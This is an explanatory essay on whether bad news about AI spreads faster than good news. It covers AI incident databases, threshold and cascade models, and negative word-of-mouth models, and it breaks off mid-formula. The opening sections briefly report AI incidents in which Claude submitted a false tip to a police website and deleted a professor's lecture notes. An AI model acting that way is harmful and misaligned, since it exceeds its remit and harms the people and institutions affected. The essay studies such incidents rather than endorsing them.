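# Does bad news about AI spread faster than good news, and what would that mean for public acceptance of AI?

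## What is an AI-incident report, and what would it mean for one to spread faster?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Examples include a self-driving car crash and the false tip that Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, submitted to a police website in 2026. Most people learn of such events through incident reports, meaning the news stories, posts and official filings that describe what happened. They learn of AI's successes in much the same way, through articles and posts that people chose to write and share.

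Negativity bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to attend to, remember or weigh bad information more than equally strong good information. If this bias affects which AI news people share, bad news could spread further than good news even when most experiences with AI are good. Do reports of AI failures spread further or faster than favourable reports about AI? If they do, could the difference turn the public against the use of AI?

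Acceptance here means people's willingness to use AI or to tolerate its use by others. This is different from how widely messages about AI spread, because a person can share an alarming story about chatbots and still use one the same day.

### Where the records come from

Two prominent public collections hold data on AI failures. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, maintains the AI Incident Database, to which the public submits reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to add entries from the news every day. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Move Fast and Mend Things* that the database had over 1,600 entries and the monitor over 17,000. By November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935.

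*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The harm is "alleged" because the database's editors record what sources claim and do not rule on whether the claims are true. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that counts as a near harm, but if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, it usually doesn't, because the safeguard worked.

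The guide also distinguishes incidents from reports. A report is one source document, so a second newspaper story, a lawsuit or a regulator's notice about the same crash is added to the existing incident as another report. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses a copy of the database downloaded in March 2025, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Incidents had about five reports on average, with a range of 1 to 58. Counting reports therefore gives the incident with the most coverage as much weight as 58 incidents with one report each.

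Human labour limits how many incidents and reports enter the AI Incident Database. Its *About* page credits one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and 3,336 reports; the next named contributor has 93 and 417. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attributed a dip in reports for 2022 to a shortfall in data collection rather than to fewer incidents. Booth (2026), in TIME, cited the database for a rise in reported incidents of 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but part of that rise may be data collection recovering after 2022.

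The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The software then repeats this sorting for each article about an event and gives the event the most common label. This process produces between 10 and 30 entries a day (the OECD gives both figures).

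The number of articles under an entry is an incomplete measure of how far a story spread, because the monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD also warns that the software is likely to treat a later article about the same event as a separate event, so a story that runs for months can be counted more than once.

The term "incident" is applied loosely, too. Recent entries include 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas and Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. Another entry, *AI-Driven Social Media Platforms Systematically Bias Public Opinion*, is a research finding that language models introduce slight biases into the posts they edit. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events is an "issue" and isn't counted as an incident.

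### What the counts leave out

Neither collection can show whether failures spread further than successes, because neither collects successes. A robot that shuts itself down in time usually gets no entry. The OECD's software does have a label, "Beneficial Use", for AI that counters some outside harm, but events with that label don't count as incidents or hazards. Research on social media can have the same gap. Rowe and colleagues started with 5.7 million Reddit posts and kept the 575,000 that described harms from AI. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) took 9,705 entries from three repositories and represented each by a single article. That suits a study of how organisations respond to failures, but it removes the differences in coverage that a study of spread would need. Data on failures alone can show which failures get the most coverage, but not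 whether a success of similar importance would have got less.

Report counts also rise for reasons other than harm. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish how often AI causes harm per unit of use, how much people use it, and how readily they notice and report harm. Reports could double in a year because each use became twice as likely to cause harm, because people used AI twice as much, or because twice as many journalists covered it.

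Self-driving cars offer a way to check a news-based count of AI incidents against mandatory reports. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report collisions within ten days, whether or not the press covers them. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most 4 self-driving incidents in any month, while the state's filings reached 22. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so one accounts for about 1.5% of the variance in the other. Shifting the series to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199. The comparison is imperfect because the database also includes Tesla crashes and some events outside California. Still, with a correlation that low, the news-based count reveals very little about the real collision rate.

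The number of reported incidents can rise while the risk per use falls. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users who had raised the subject. The AI Incident Database held 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. From data on usage and response quality, the researchers estimated that such failures rose from 2.4 million conversations to 4 million, while conversations in which a failure could have occurred rose from 4 million to 12 million. The failure rate therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, although total harm grew. These estimates are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to the whole industry, and they give only 58.6% weight to the interpretation that use rose and risk per use fell.

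Media attention can raise or lower incident counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that more public interest in AI brings in more reports, but that single failures may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Attention also shifts between subjects. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining coverage relative to others while some are fading. The databases, in turn, are a source for news stories. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline cited a "study" finding that such fraud was taking place on an industrial scale.

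Some kinds of harm rarely reach an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass. Someone has to detect it, recognise AI as its cause, record it and disclose it, and the report then has to be picked up by the database and judged in scope. The losses multiply. With invented numbers, if a kind of harm passes each filter 80% of the time, about 26% of cases reach the database, and if it passes each filter half the time, fewer than 2% do. A shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in English gets through easily, while a credit-scoring model that marks down certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country usually doesn't. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines incidents involving children, finds the same skew towards acute and alarming events. A child's dependence on a chatbot builds slowly and rarely produces a single event that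 someone could report.

### What "faster" could mean

The valence of a message is whether it is positive, negative or neutral about its subject. Software often estimates it from vocabulary. The OECD's *Event Registry data* page describes a tool that scores the first five sentences of an article from −1 to 1, where scores below −0.1 are negative and scores above 0.1 are positive. That method could rate a flat account of a fatal crash as neutral, and a cheerful story about AI that catches fraudsters as negative because it is full of words like "fraud". Articles that mention AI and contain negative words are therefore a different set from articles that are negative about AI.

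"Spreads faster" is even vaguer. Literally, it refers to how quickly a message reaches a given audience, such as its first 1,000 readers. People often use it to mean the final number of shares, which can rank the same messages differently. An alarming post might reach 1,000 people in an hour and then stop spreading, while a favourable one takes two days to reach 1,000 but eventually reaches 10,000.

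Cascades, in which each person's sharing prompts others to share, also differ in shape. Suppose two posts are each shared 40 times. The first gets all 40 shares directly from its author's followers. Its depth, the number of steps in the longest chain, is 1, and its breadth, the largest number of shares at any single step, is 40. The second passes from one person to the next 40 times, so its depth is 40 and its breadth is 1. An account with a large following can produce a wide cascade almost by itself, but a deep one requires people with no connection to the author to keep finding the message worth passing on.

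The share rate is the chance that someone who sees a message passes it on. It is the most closely related of these quantities to negativity bias, but it is hard to measure because researchers have to know how many people saw the message and didn't pass it on. Reach is the total number of people who see a whole set of messages, or the total number of views those messages get.

These can differ widely. Suppose that in one month people write 100 negative posts about AI, which get 40 shares each, and 400 positive posts, which get 15 shares each. A platform's ranking software shows each negative post to 2,000 people and each positive post to 300.

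| | Negative posts | Positive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 100 | 400 |
| Shares per post | 40 | 15 |
| Total shares | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Views per post | 2,000 | 300 |
| Total views (reach) | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| Share rate per view | 2% | 5% |

Whether bad news or good news does better among these 500 posts depends on the measure. Negative posts average 40 shares each and positive posts 15, but positive posts get more shares in total, 6,000 to 4,000, because there are so many more of them. Negative posts have the greater reach, yet a person who sees a positive post is more than twice as likely to share it as a person who sees a negative one. Negative posts therefore get more shares each this month because the ranking software shows them to more people, not because readers prefer bad news.

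An increase in the number of negative items can change the outcome even if readers' sharing habits stay the same. If people wrote 200 negative posts instead of 100, at 40 shares each, the negative total would be 8,000 shares and would exceed the positive total. The number of negative items should also be compared with the total amount of AI news. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

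The table doesn't measure acceptance. The 4,000 negative shares might come from 400 people who had opposed AI for years and shared ten posts each. People also share stories to dispute or mock them. To find out whether acceptance fell, researchers would have to survey people or observe whether they use AI less.

### A crash and a safe year

Even with perfect records of sharing, researchers would still have to decide which good news to compare with which bad news. A self-driving car crash happens to someone at a particular time and place, while the corresponding benefit, a year in which the car hits nobody, can't be tied to a single moment.

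Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, proposed 12 factors that help an event become news. One is frequency. According to the summary in *What Is News?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2001), an event that unfolds at about the pace of the news medium, such as a murder, is more likely to become news than a social trend that takes years. Intensity and lack of ambiguity also help. Besides being bad news, a crash has all three advantages over a safe year. If a report of the crash gets ten times as many shares as a report of the safe year, valence (whether the news is good or bad) may explain the whole gap or none of it, because the reports also differ in novelty and severity.

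A fair test of whether bad news spreads faster than good news would compare stories that are equally surprising and equally serious. For example, a story about a robotaxi that hits a child could be paired with one about a robotaxi that stops for a child whom a human driver would have hit, or a story about a program that misses a tumour with one about a program that finds a tumour doctors had missed. Such pairs are scarce, and they are still not quite even, because readers of the rescue story have to trust that the child would otherwise have been harmed, while the crash story requires no such assumption.

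To isolate negativity bias, researchers have to compare good and bad news stories that are matched on other traits, such as novelty. Studying public acceptance may call for an unmatched comparison. If AI's failures mostly arrive as sudden events and its benefits arrive slowly, controlling for novelty would remove part of the difference that people actually see in the news and that might affect their acceptance of AI.

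If people shared bad news at a higher rate than good news, they would not necessarily be making a mistake. Galtung (2020) gave the example of a driver listening to the radio, for whom news of a boulder just past the next sharp turn matters more than news that the road ahead is curvy but smooth. A reader who shares a crash report but ignores news of a safe year may be passing on the kind of warning that driver would want.

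## How do threshold models explain mass reactions?

Sharing a crash report takes a second or two. Giving up a useful AI tool or refusing to use one at work is harder, and many people would first look at what others were doing. Threshold models describe decisions that depend on what other people do. A person's threshold is the number or share of other people who must act before that person acts too. Given everyone's thresholds, researchers can work out how many people will end up acting.

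*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) sets out the best-known threshold model. It covers yes-or-no decisions whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others make the same choice, such as joining a riot, going on strike or walking out of a boring lecture. The police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a big riot than in a small one, so joining becomes less risky as the crowd grows. Each person joins once the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which happens at different crowd sizes for different people.

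*Social and Information Networks* (2023), a set of University of Toronto lecture slides, derives a threshold for people who gain from making the same choice as their contacts. Suppose a designer can keep using an AI tool and gain 3 points for each colleague who also uses it, or drop it and gain 2 points for each colleague who also works without it. If a share p of the colleagues has dropped the tool, keeping it is worth 3(1 − p) points per colleague and dropping it is worth 2p. The two are equal when p is 60%, so that is the designer's threshold for dropping the tool. If bad news cut the tool's value from 3 points to 2, the threshold would fall to 50%, even if no colleague had dropped the tool yet.

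### A crowd of 100

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter suggested that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as a "demented troublemaker" among "solid citizens", although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

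Outcomes are therefore a poor guide to average attitudes. A mass boycott of an AI product wouldn't prove that most people strongly objected to it, and a calm public might start a boycott if just one or two more people were willing to join.

A group with more people ready to act first can produce a smaller reaction. In *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, Harris and Topaz (2026) compare two groups of ten people with an average threshold of 4.5. In one group, the thresholds run from 0 to 9, and all ten people act. In the other, five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9. The first five act at once, but the rest each need nine others to act first, so no one else joins.

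Chance can also determine whether a crowd riots. Suppose a city's residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculated that about 37% of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0%, so nobody riots. Another 14% contain exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%, so one person riots alone. About half of all crowds therefore do almost nothing, even though everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly one person at each threshold.

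Friendships also change the result. A person with a threshold of 50% would stay out of a riot that 48 people in a crowd of 100 had joined. But if this person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, the crowd counts as 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. In simulations with friendships of this kind, the evenly spread crowd most often ended with one rioter instead of 100. Friendships changed the outcome far less in the crowd with the gap at threshold 1, which rarely got past five or ten rioters.

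### Where a crowd settles

To find the outcome for any set of thresholds, Granovetter defined F(r) as the share of people whose threshold is at or below r. If a share r(t) of the crowd has joined by step t, everyone with a threshold at or below r(t) will have joined by the next step:

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

For example, if 60% of a crowd has joined after two steps, and 70% of its members have thresholds of 60% or less, then 70% will have joined after three steps. People stop joining when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined.

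On a graph of F against r, these resting points lie where the curve meets the diagonal, the line where F(r) equals r. In the crowd of 100, the curve stays one person above the diagonal until everyone has joined. F(0%) is 1%, F(1%) is 2%, and so on. Raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 lowers F(1%) to 1%, so the curve now touches the diagonal there and the riot stops at one person.

Granovetter found equally abrupt changes when thresholds followed a bell curve. He kept the average at 25% and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around the average. As the spread grew, the final number of rioters in a crowd of 100 rose slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of roughly 12.2 it jumped to nearly 100. Applying the rule to a crowd on each side of that point gives these figures:

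| Step | Joined, standard deviation 12 | Joined, standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% |
| 6 | 4% | 10% |
| 9 | 4% | 23% |
| 10 | 4% | 45% |
| 11 | 4% | 94% |
| 12 | 4% | 100% |

Halfway through, nine in ten people in the second crowd are still bystanders. Most of those who join do so in three steps near the end, so extrapolating from the early steps would badly underestimate how many people join.

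Only some resting points are stable. With a standard deviation of 12, F(r) equals r at about 4%, at about 9% and at nearly 100%. Around 4%, an extra 1% of the crowd draws in less than another 1%, so a small disturbance dies out. Around 9%, an extra 1% draws in more than another 1%, so participation keeps growing. If a false rumour briefly brought 7% of this crowd into the riot, participation would sink back to about 4%, provided people could leave. If the rumour brought in 10%, nearly everyone would follow. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling, working on similar models at about the same time, also found that one population can have several resting points.

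### Reactions that only look like cascades

When it starts to rain, people on a street open their umbrellas at about the same time, mostly because of the rain rather than because they are copying each other. Granovetter took this example from the sociologist Max Weber to show the limits of threshold models. If nearly everyone has a threshold of 0% or 100%, other people's behaviour hardly matters and the model explains nothing.

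A sudden drop in the use of an AI product is not, by itself, evidence of a cascade, because people may be reacting to the same news rather than to each other. Suppose 1,000 people cancel their robotaxi rides the morning after a crash because each of them read about it. Bookings fall as steeply as they would in a cascade, but the size of the fall depends on how many people the report reached and how many of those it persuaded.

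People also have to see what others do. Granovetter described villages where women kept their use of birth control private, so other women who would have followed them didn't know that enough had already started. Similarly, if employees quietly stopped using a chatbot, their colleagues wouldn't know how many had stopped.

Thresholds are hard to measure before anyone acts. After people act, researchers can estimate each person's threshold from the number who acted earlier, but using that estimate to explain the order in which they acted would be circular. Granovetter reports a better test by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier worked out how thresholds related to women's circumstances in 18 villages, then used the result to predict adoption in the other five. The threshold model did far better than ordinary statistical methods when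 those circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less. However, nobody could have measured some of the circumstances before the women decided, so the test overstates how well the model can predict behavior in advance.

### Who can tip whom

In Granovetter's basic model, everyone can see the whole crowd. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) instead gives each person a limited set of contacts. A person with k contacts acts once a threshold fraction φ of them have acted. Each contact makes up 1/k of the set, so a single contact can tip a person only if φ ≤ 1/k, meaning the person has at most 1/φ contacts. Someone with a threshold of 20% will follow one contact out of five, but not one out of six.

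Watts calls people "vulnerable" if one contact acting is enough to make them act. If a single person starts the process in a large, sparse network, almost nobody will have two contacts who acted early, so only vulnerable people can carry it forward at first. For a large cascade, the vulnerable people must also form a connected cluster that extends through the network. Even a thousand of them would not spread it far if they were scattered among people who need two or more contacts to act first.

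Watts derived a condition for such a cluster to exist in a random network. Let p(k) be the share of people with k contacts, ρ(k) the share of those people who are vulnerable, and z the average number of contacts. Large cascades become possible when the following sum, taken over every value of k, exceeds z:

Σ k(k − 1) ρ(k) p(k) > z

The reasoning resembles that for an epidemic. Suppose someone has just acted. Well-connected people appear on more contact lists, so the chance that one of this person's contacts has k contacts is k × p(k)/z rather than p(k). That contact is vulnerable with probability ρ(k) and, if tipped, can influence k − 1 other people. Multiplying these terms and summing over k gives the average number of onward links that each link creates. If that number is above 1, the chain tends to grow. For instance, if everyone has four contacts, the condition becomes 3ρ > 1, so more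 than a third of people must be vulnerable.

Both very sparse and very dense networks block large cascades. In a sparse network, most people are vulnerable because they have few contacts, so each one makes up a large fraction of the total. But when people average less than about one contact each, the network breaks into small, disconnected groups, and the behaviour can't spread beyond the group where it began. In a dense network, the behaviour has plenty of routes, but one contact is too small a fraction to make most people adopt it. If everyone has a threshold of 18%, only people with five contacts or fewer are vulnerable, and Watts's condition holds for random networks in which people average between about 1 and just under 6 contacts.

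Within that range, a cascade that takes over the vulnerable cluster usually spreads much further. People who would have ignored one contact now have several contacts who have acted, so they act too. In Watts's simulations of 10,000 people, successful cascades typically reached everyone connected to the main network.

Cascades come in all sizes near the sparse end of the range, but near the dense end almost all of them die immediately and a very rare one takes over the whole network. In one set of 1,000 simulated shocks close to the dense end, only one spread through the whole network, and nothing distinguished it in advance from the other 999. If public opinion about AI worked this way, a long run of AI incidents without a public reaction would be little evidence about whether the next one would cause a reaction. But a public that never reacts would produce the same run, so the model offers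 no warning that observers could act on.

Well-connected people are good at starting cascades but hard to draw into them. If 2% of people belong to the vulnerable cluster, someone with four contacts has about an 8% chance of knowing at least one member, while someone with 100 contacts has an 87% chance. But with a threshold of 18%, the person with 100 contacts won't act until 18 of those contacts have. In Watts's model, variation in thresholds makes large cascades more likely, but variation in the number of contacts makes them less likely, because people whose few contacts make them vulnerable can influence few others.

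Watts counts only the contacts whose choices are relevant to the decision. A lawyer may follow 2,000 accounts but consult only four colleagues about whether to trust a chatbot. If 200 contacts were relevant, one of them could tip only a person whose threshold is 0.5% or lower. Social media users often have hundreds of contacts, but that alone doesn't place them far beyond the dense end.

The speed of a cascade depends on delays as well as thresholds. *Complex contagions with timers* (Oh and Porter, 2018) models people who wait for some time after their threshold is met before adopting. Varying the wait from person to person, while keeping the average the same, could slow or speed up a cascade. A group of four people who all knew one another took 40% longer to adopt fully, because the group had to wait for its slowest member. In a small network with more than one route, adoption took 9% less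 time on average, because it could spread around slow people.

### Why news can travel where behaviour can't

A simple contagion can spread through a single contact. If a friend tells you the result of a football match, for example, you can pass it on without hearing it from anyone else. A complex contagion needs reinforcement from several people to spread. Ordinary news is usually simple, while behaviour that involves sacrifice or controversy is often complex.

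Five years before the threshold paper, Granovetter (1973) argued that acquaintances matter more than close friends for spreading things. Close friends tend to know the same people, so a rumour passed between them keeps reaching people who have already heard it. An acquaintance is more likely to carry it into a different social circle. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, accept this for news and disease but show that it can fail for behaviour.

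They define complex contagion by the number of sources, not the number of exposures. If each exposure to something has a 10% chance of persuading you, ten exposures have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but this is still a simple contagion because all ten can come from one person. In a complex contagion with a threshold of two, a colleague who complains about an AI tool ten times counts as one source, and you would need to hear the complaint from a second person to be persuaded.

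Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need several sources. The behaviour may be worthwhile only when enough others take part, as with a strike. People may doubt a claim until someone independent confirms it, or they may fear looking odd until their friends have acted. Excitement and anger also build up in groups. News can spread as a complex contagion too, because people may not pass on a bizarre story about a chatbot until a second person confirms it.

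Suppose 100 people stand in a circle, and each knows the nearest two people on each side. News that starts with person 1 moves two places per step, so it takes 25 steps to reach person 50. If persons 1 and 50 also know each other, the news reaches person 50 in one step and starts spreading from there as well.

Now suppose that people stop using an AI tool only after two of their contacts have stopped, and that persons 1 and 2 stop. Person 3 knows both and stops too. Person 4 knows persons 2 and 3 and also stops, and the stopping spreads around the circle in this way. The link between persons 1 and 50 doesn't make person 50 stop, because person 50 has only one contact who has stopped. Starting the spread on the far side takes three links from people who have stopped: two to person 50, and one to a neighbour of person 50, who then has person 50 as a second contact who has stopped.

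Long-distance links can also hinder the spread of a behaviour if they replace local ones. If person 1 knows person 50 instead of person 3, then persons 3 and 4 each have only one contact who has stopped. The behaviour can no longer spread in that direction, although news still spreads easily. Centola and Macy call the number of links between two neighbourhoods the width of the bridge. In this circle, a behaviour with a threshold of two needs a bridge at least three links wide, while news needs only one link.

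Because spread is easily blocked on a circle, the researchers also simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each with eight contacts, and replaced a growing share of local links with random ones. News spread faster as the share rose. For behaviour that people adopted only after two of their eight contacts had, a few random links made no difference, a moderate number sped up the spread, and more than about 10% stopped it. With a threshold of three contacts, the limit was about 3%. The change was abrupt, with the behaviour reaching either more than 99% of people or fewer than 1% in every run.

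Long links may hinder the spread of behaviour less if people are less predictable. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) argues that long links speed up the spread again once some people occasionally act before others have met their threshold. These people can start the behaviour in a new area without waiting for a wide bridge. Centola and Macy had also tested random variation and found that long links still slowed the spread, but in their version people could drop the behaviour by chance as well as take it up. The disagreement is partly about how often people act on a single example, which simulations can't settle. Later experiments have studied how people respond to reinforcement.

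*Complex contagions* (2022) points out that large groups of peers on sites such as Facebook can form wide bridges even between places that are far apart. For example, a professional group with members from 30 countries could give each member several contacts who have given up the same AI tool.

### Bridges that work in one direction

Behaviour may spread in only one direction between two people, even when the link between them is mutual. In *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025) show how thresholds alone produce this effect, even when everyone is equally influential.

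In a simple example, everyone in two offices knows all the colleagues in their own office and drops an AI tool once two of their contacts have dropped it. Ann, Bo and Cy work in London, and Dee and Eli work in Paris. Ann and Bo both know Dee, and Cy knows Eli. If London drops the tool first, Dee drops it because Ann and Bo have. Eli then drops it because Cy and Dee have, and the rest of Paris follows because they all know Dee and Eli. If Paris drops the tool first, London keeps using it, because Ann and Bo each know only Dee in Paris and Cy knows only Eli. If Bo rather than Cy had known Eli, the behaviour could have spread both ways across the same number of links.

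Tschofenig and Guilbeault looked for such one-way routes in simulated networks, friendship networks from 86 American schools and social networks from 43 Indian villages. Higher thresholds made spread more one-sided in all of them. Among links that could carry a complex contagion, those joining more distant parts of a network were also more one-sided.

Simple contagions spread mostly from well-connected people to less connected ones, but moderately complex contagions tended to spread the other way when people responded to the share of their contacts who had acted. With a threshold of 10%, someone with 200 contacts waits for 20 of them to act, while someone with ten contacts needs only one. People on the edge of a network also often belong to tight groups that provide the reinforcement a complex contagion needs. This reversal didn't occur when thresholds were a fixed number of people instead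 of a share. In the school networks, it faded at thresholds of around 20%, where little spread at all.

The contagions were simulated on real networks, so the results concern how behavior would spread if people had thresholds. They suggest that the people who spread news of an AI incident most widely may not be the ones who start a move away from using AI. A celebrity could tell millions of people about a chatbot's mistake in an afternoon, while the decision to stop using the chatbot might spread from small groups of friends or colleagues who had all stopped together.

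### Herds that rest on little evidence

People may also follow others because they assume the others know something. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, define an informational cascade as a situation in which it makes sense to copy earlier choices whatever your own information suggests. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar theory the same year.

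Suppose lawyers decide one after another whether to adopt an AI tool. The tool is good, but they start out thinking it equally likely to be good or bad. Each lawyer tries it privately, and a trial gives the right impression 70% of the time. Lawyers can see what earlier lawyers chose but not how their trials went. If a lawyer's evidence is evenly balanced, they go by their own trial.

The first two lawyers each have a bad trial and reject the tool. The third has a good trial but can infer two bad ones from the earlier rejections, so the evidence is two to one against the tool and the third lawyer rejects it too. The fourth learns nothing from the third's rejection, because the third would have rejected the tool after either kind of trial. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also rejects the tool, as does everyone after that. A thousand lawyers could reject a good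 tool because the first two had bad trials. With these numbers, the chance that the profession ends up rejecting it is about 16%.

Every lawyer in this example reasons correctly, but their private trials stop affecting their choices, so later lawyers can't learn from those trials. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, describe this as a complete blockage of learning.

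The same process makes the herd easy to reverse. Suppose a legal magazine publishes one favourable trial, no more reliable than any lawyer's own. If the next lawyer also has a good trial, there are two pieces of evidence on each side, and that lawyer adopts the tool. Choices then depend on private experience again, as they did at the start, and lawyers may soon start to favour the tool. If the next lawyer has a bad trial instead, the herd of rejections resumes. One article can matter this much because a thousand earlier rejections provide evidence of only two bad trials.

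A herd of adopters is just as fragile. If lawyers took up an AI tool after two lucky trials, one published failure would be enough to make the next lawyer who had a bad trial reject it, and others might then do the same. Their reaction would be sensible because they had adopted the tool on so little evidence, though to an outsider it would look like an overreaction to a single incident.

Harris and Topaz contrast this fragility with self-reinforcing threshold cascades, but their model assumes permanence, since nobody in it can stop once they have started. The difference still matters for what could restore the use of AI after a mass retreat. A good public test might win back lawyers who avoided a tool because they took their colleagues' avoidance as evidence that it was unreliable. It would do much less for a lawyer whose clients refuse to pay for work done with AI, because the lawyer would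 lose those fees whether or not the tool works.

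## What changes in the models when negative messages carry more weight?

The threshold models described so far treat adopting an AI tool and abandoning one the same way. If negativity bias is real, that is too simple. Researchers have tried adding the bias to models of spread, but they disagree about where it belongs, and the results depend heavily on where they put it.

Marketing models of how new products catch on used to include only favourable word of mouth. In *Introduction Strategy for New Products with Positive and Negative Word-of-Mouth*, Mahajan, Muller and Kerin (1984) let buyers also pass on unfavourable and indifferent messages, with the unfavourable ones dominating. They used the model to work out when a company should advertise, and to forecast attendance for the film *Gandhi* in Dallas. *A Market Entry Timing Model for New Technologies* (1986) added that a company can cause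 its own bad word of mouth by launching a technology before it is ready, and applied this to the US Department of Energy's solar power programme.

Later models simulated individual people connected in a network. *Social Anti-Percolation and Negative Word of Mouth* (Erez, Moldovan and Solomon, 2004) proposed that negative word of mouth explains why many products fail even though market surveys had found plenty of potential buyers. In the simulations in *The NPV of bad news* (2007), a few dissatisfied customers substantially harmed a company, partly because acquaintances carried their complaints into new social circles.

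### Opinions that sour along a chain

In *Influence Maximization in Social Networks When Negative Opinions May Emerge and Propagate* (2011), Chen, Collins and colleagues studied which people a company should give free samples to. In their model, everyone starts neutral, and anyone who tries the product likes it with probability q, the quality factor, and otherwise dislikes it. People who like it may persuade their contacts to try it, and those contacts have the same chance of liking it. People who dislike it may warn their contacts, and a contact who takes in the warning always turns negative. Nobody changes their mind afterwards.

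Suppose a company gives an AI writing tool to the first person in a long line of people, each of whom always passes their opinion to the next. The first person likes the tool with probability q. The second turns positive only if the first did and the second's own trial also goes well, so the chance is q × q. For the person d steps from the start, d + 1 trials in a row must go well:

chance of a positive view at distance d = q^(d+1)

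If 90% of people who try the tool are happy with it, the chance of liking it is 0.90 for the first person, 0.66 at distance 3 and 0.48 at distance 6. The person at distance 6 is therefore slightly more likely to dislike the tool than to like it.

Most of that dislike is second-hand. The person at distance 6 tries the tool only if all six people before them liked it, which happens 53% of the time. If they try it, they have a 10% chance of a bad trial, so overall they have a 5% chance of disliking the tool from experience and a 47% chance of disliking it because of a warning.

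Bad news and good news travel equally far in this model, because a warning and a recommendation are equally likely to cross a given link. If each link worked only half the time, 12.5% of messages would reach distance 3, whatever the value of q. The quality factor affects only the share of people reached who are positive, which would still be 66%.

Chen and colleagues justify the rule with the example of a co-worker who finds a cockroach in a restaurant meal. You would probably avoid the restaurant and tell your friends about the cockroach without having seen it. If the co-worker had praised the food, you would probably eat there yourself before recommending it. People can behave this way without weighing bad information irrationally. Someone who heeds a warning never finds out whether it was right, as someone who follows a recommendation does, so mistaken warnings survive more easily than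 mistaken praise.

The rule also changes whom a company should approach first. One person might be in a cluster, with 19 direct contacts who have no further contacts, while another is at the head of a line of 100 people. If every trial goes well, the line produces 100 satisfied people and the cluster only 20. If 90% go well, the line produces about 9 on average and the cluster about 16. Even an endless line would average only 9, because eventually somebody has a bad trial and everyone after that hears a warning.

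### Room to disagree

Yang, Wang and Truong (2019), in *Online Learning and Optimization Under a New Linear-Threshold Model with Negative Influence*, think this bias is too strong, because friends' strong opinions about a controversial subject might lead someone to look into it and reach a different conclusion. They also object that every person in the model has the same q.

Their alternative is a threshold model. Each of a person's contacts has a weight, and the weights add up to 100% or less. Each person gets a random threshold between 0% and 100%, and forms an opinion once the total weight of contacts who already have one reaches that threshold. Positive and negative contacts count equally, because an argument among friends draws attention to a subject whichever side each friend is on.

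Which opinion they form depends partly on their own leanings. Let a be a person's own leaning towards a positive view, b their leaning towards a negative one, and s the share of recent influence that was positive. Then:

chance of a positive view = a + (1 − a − b) × s

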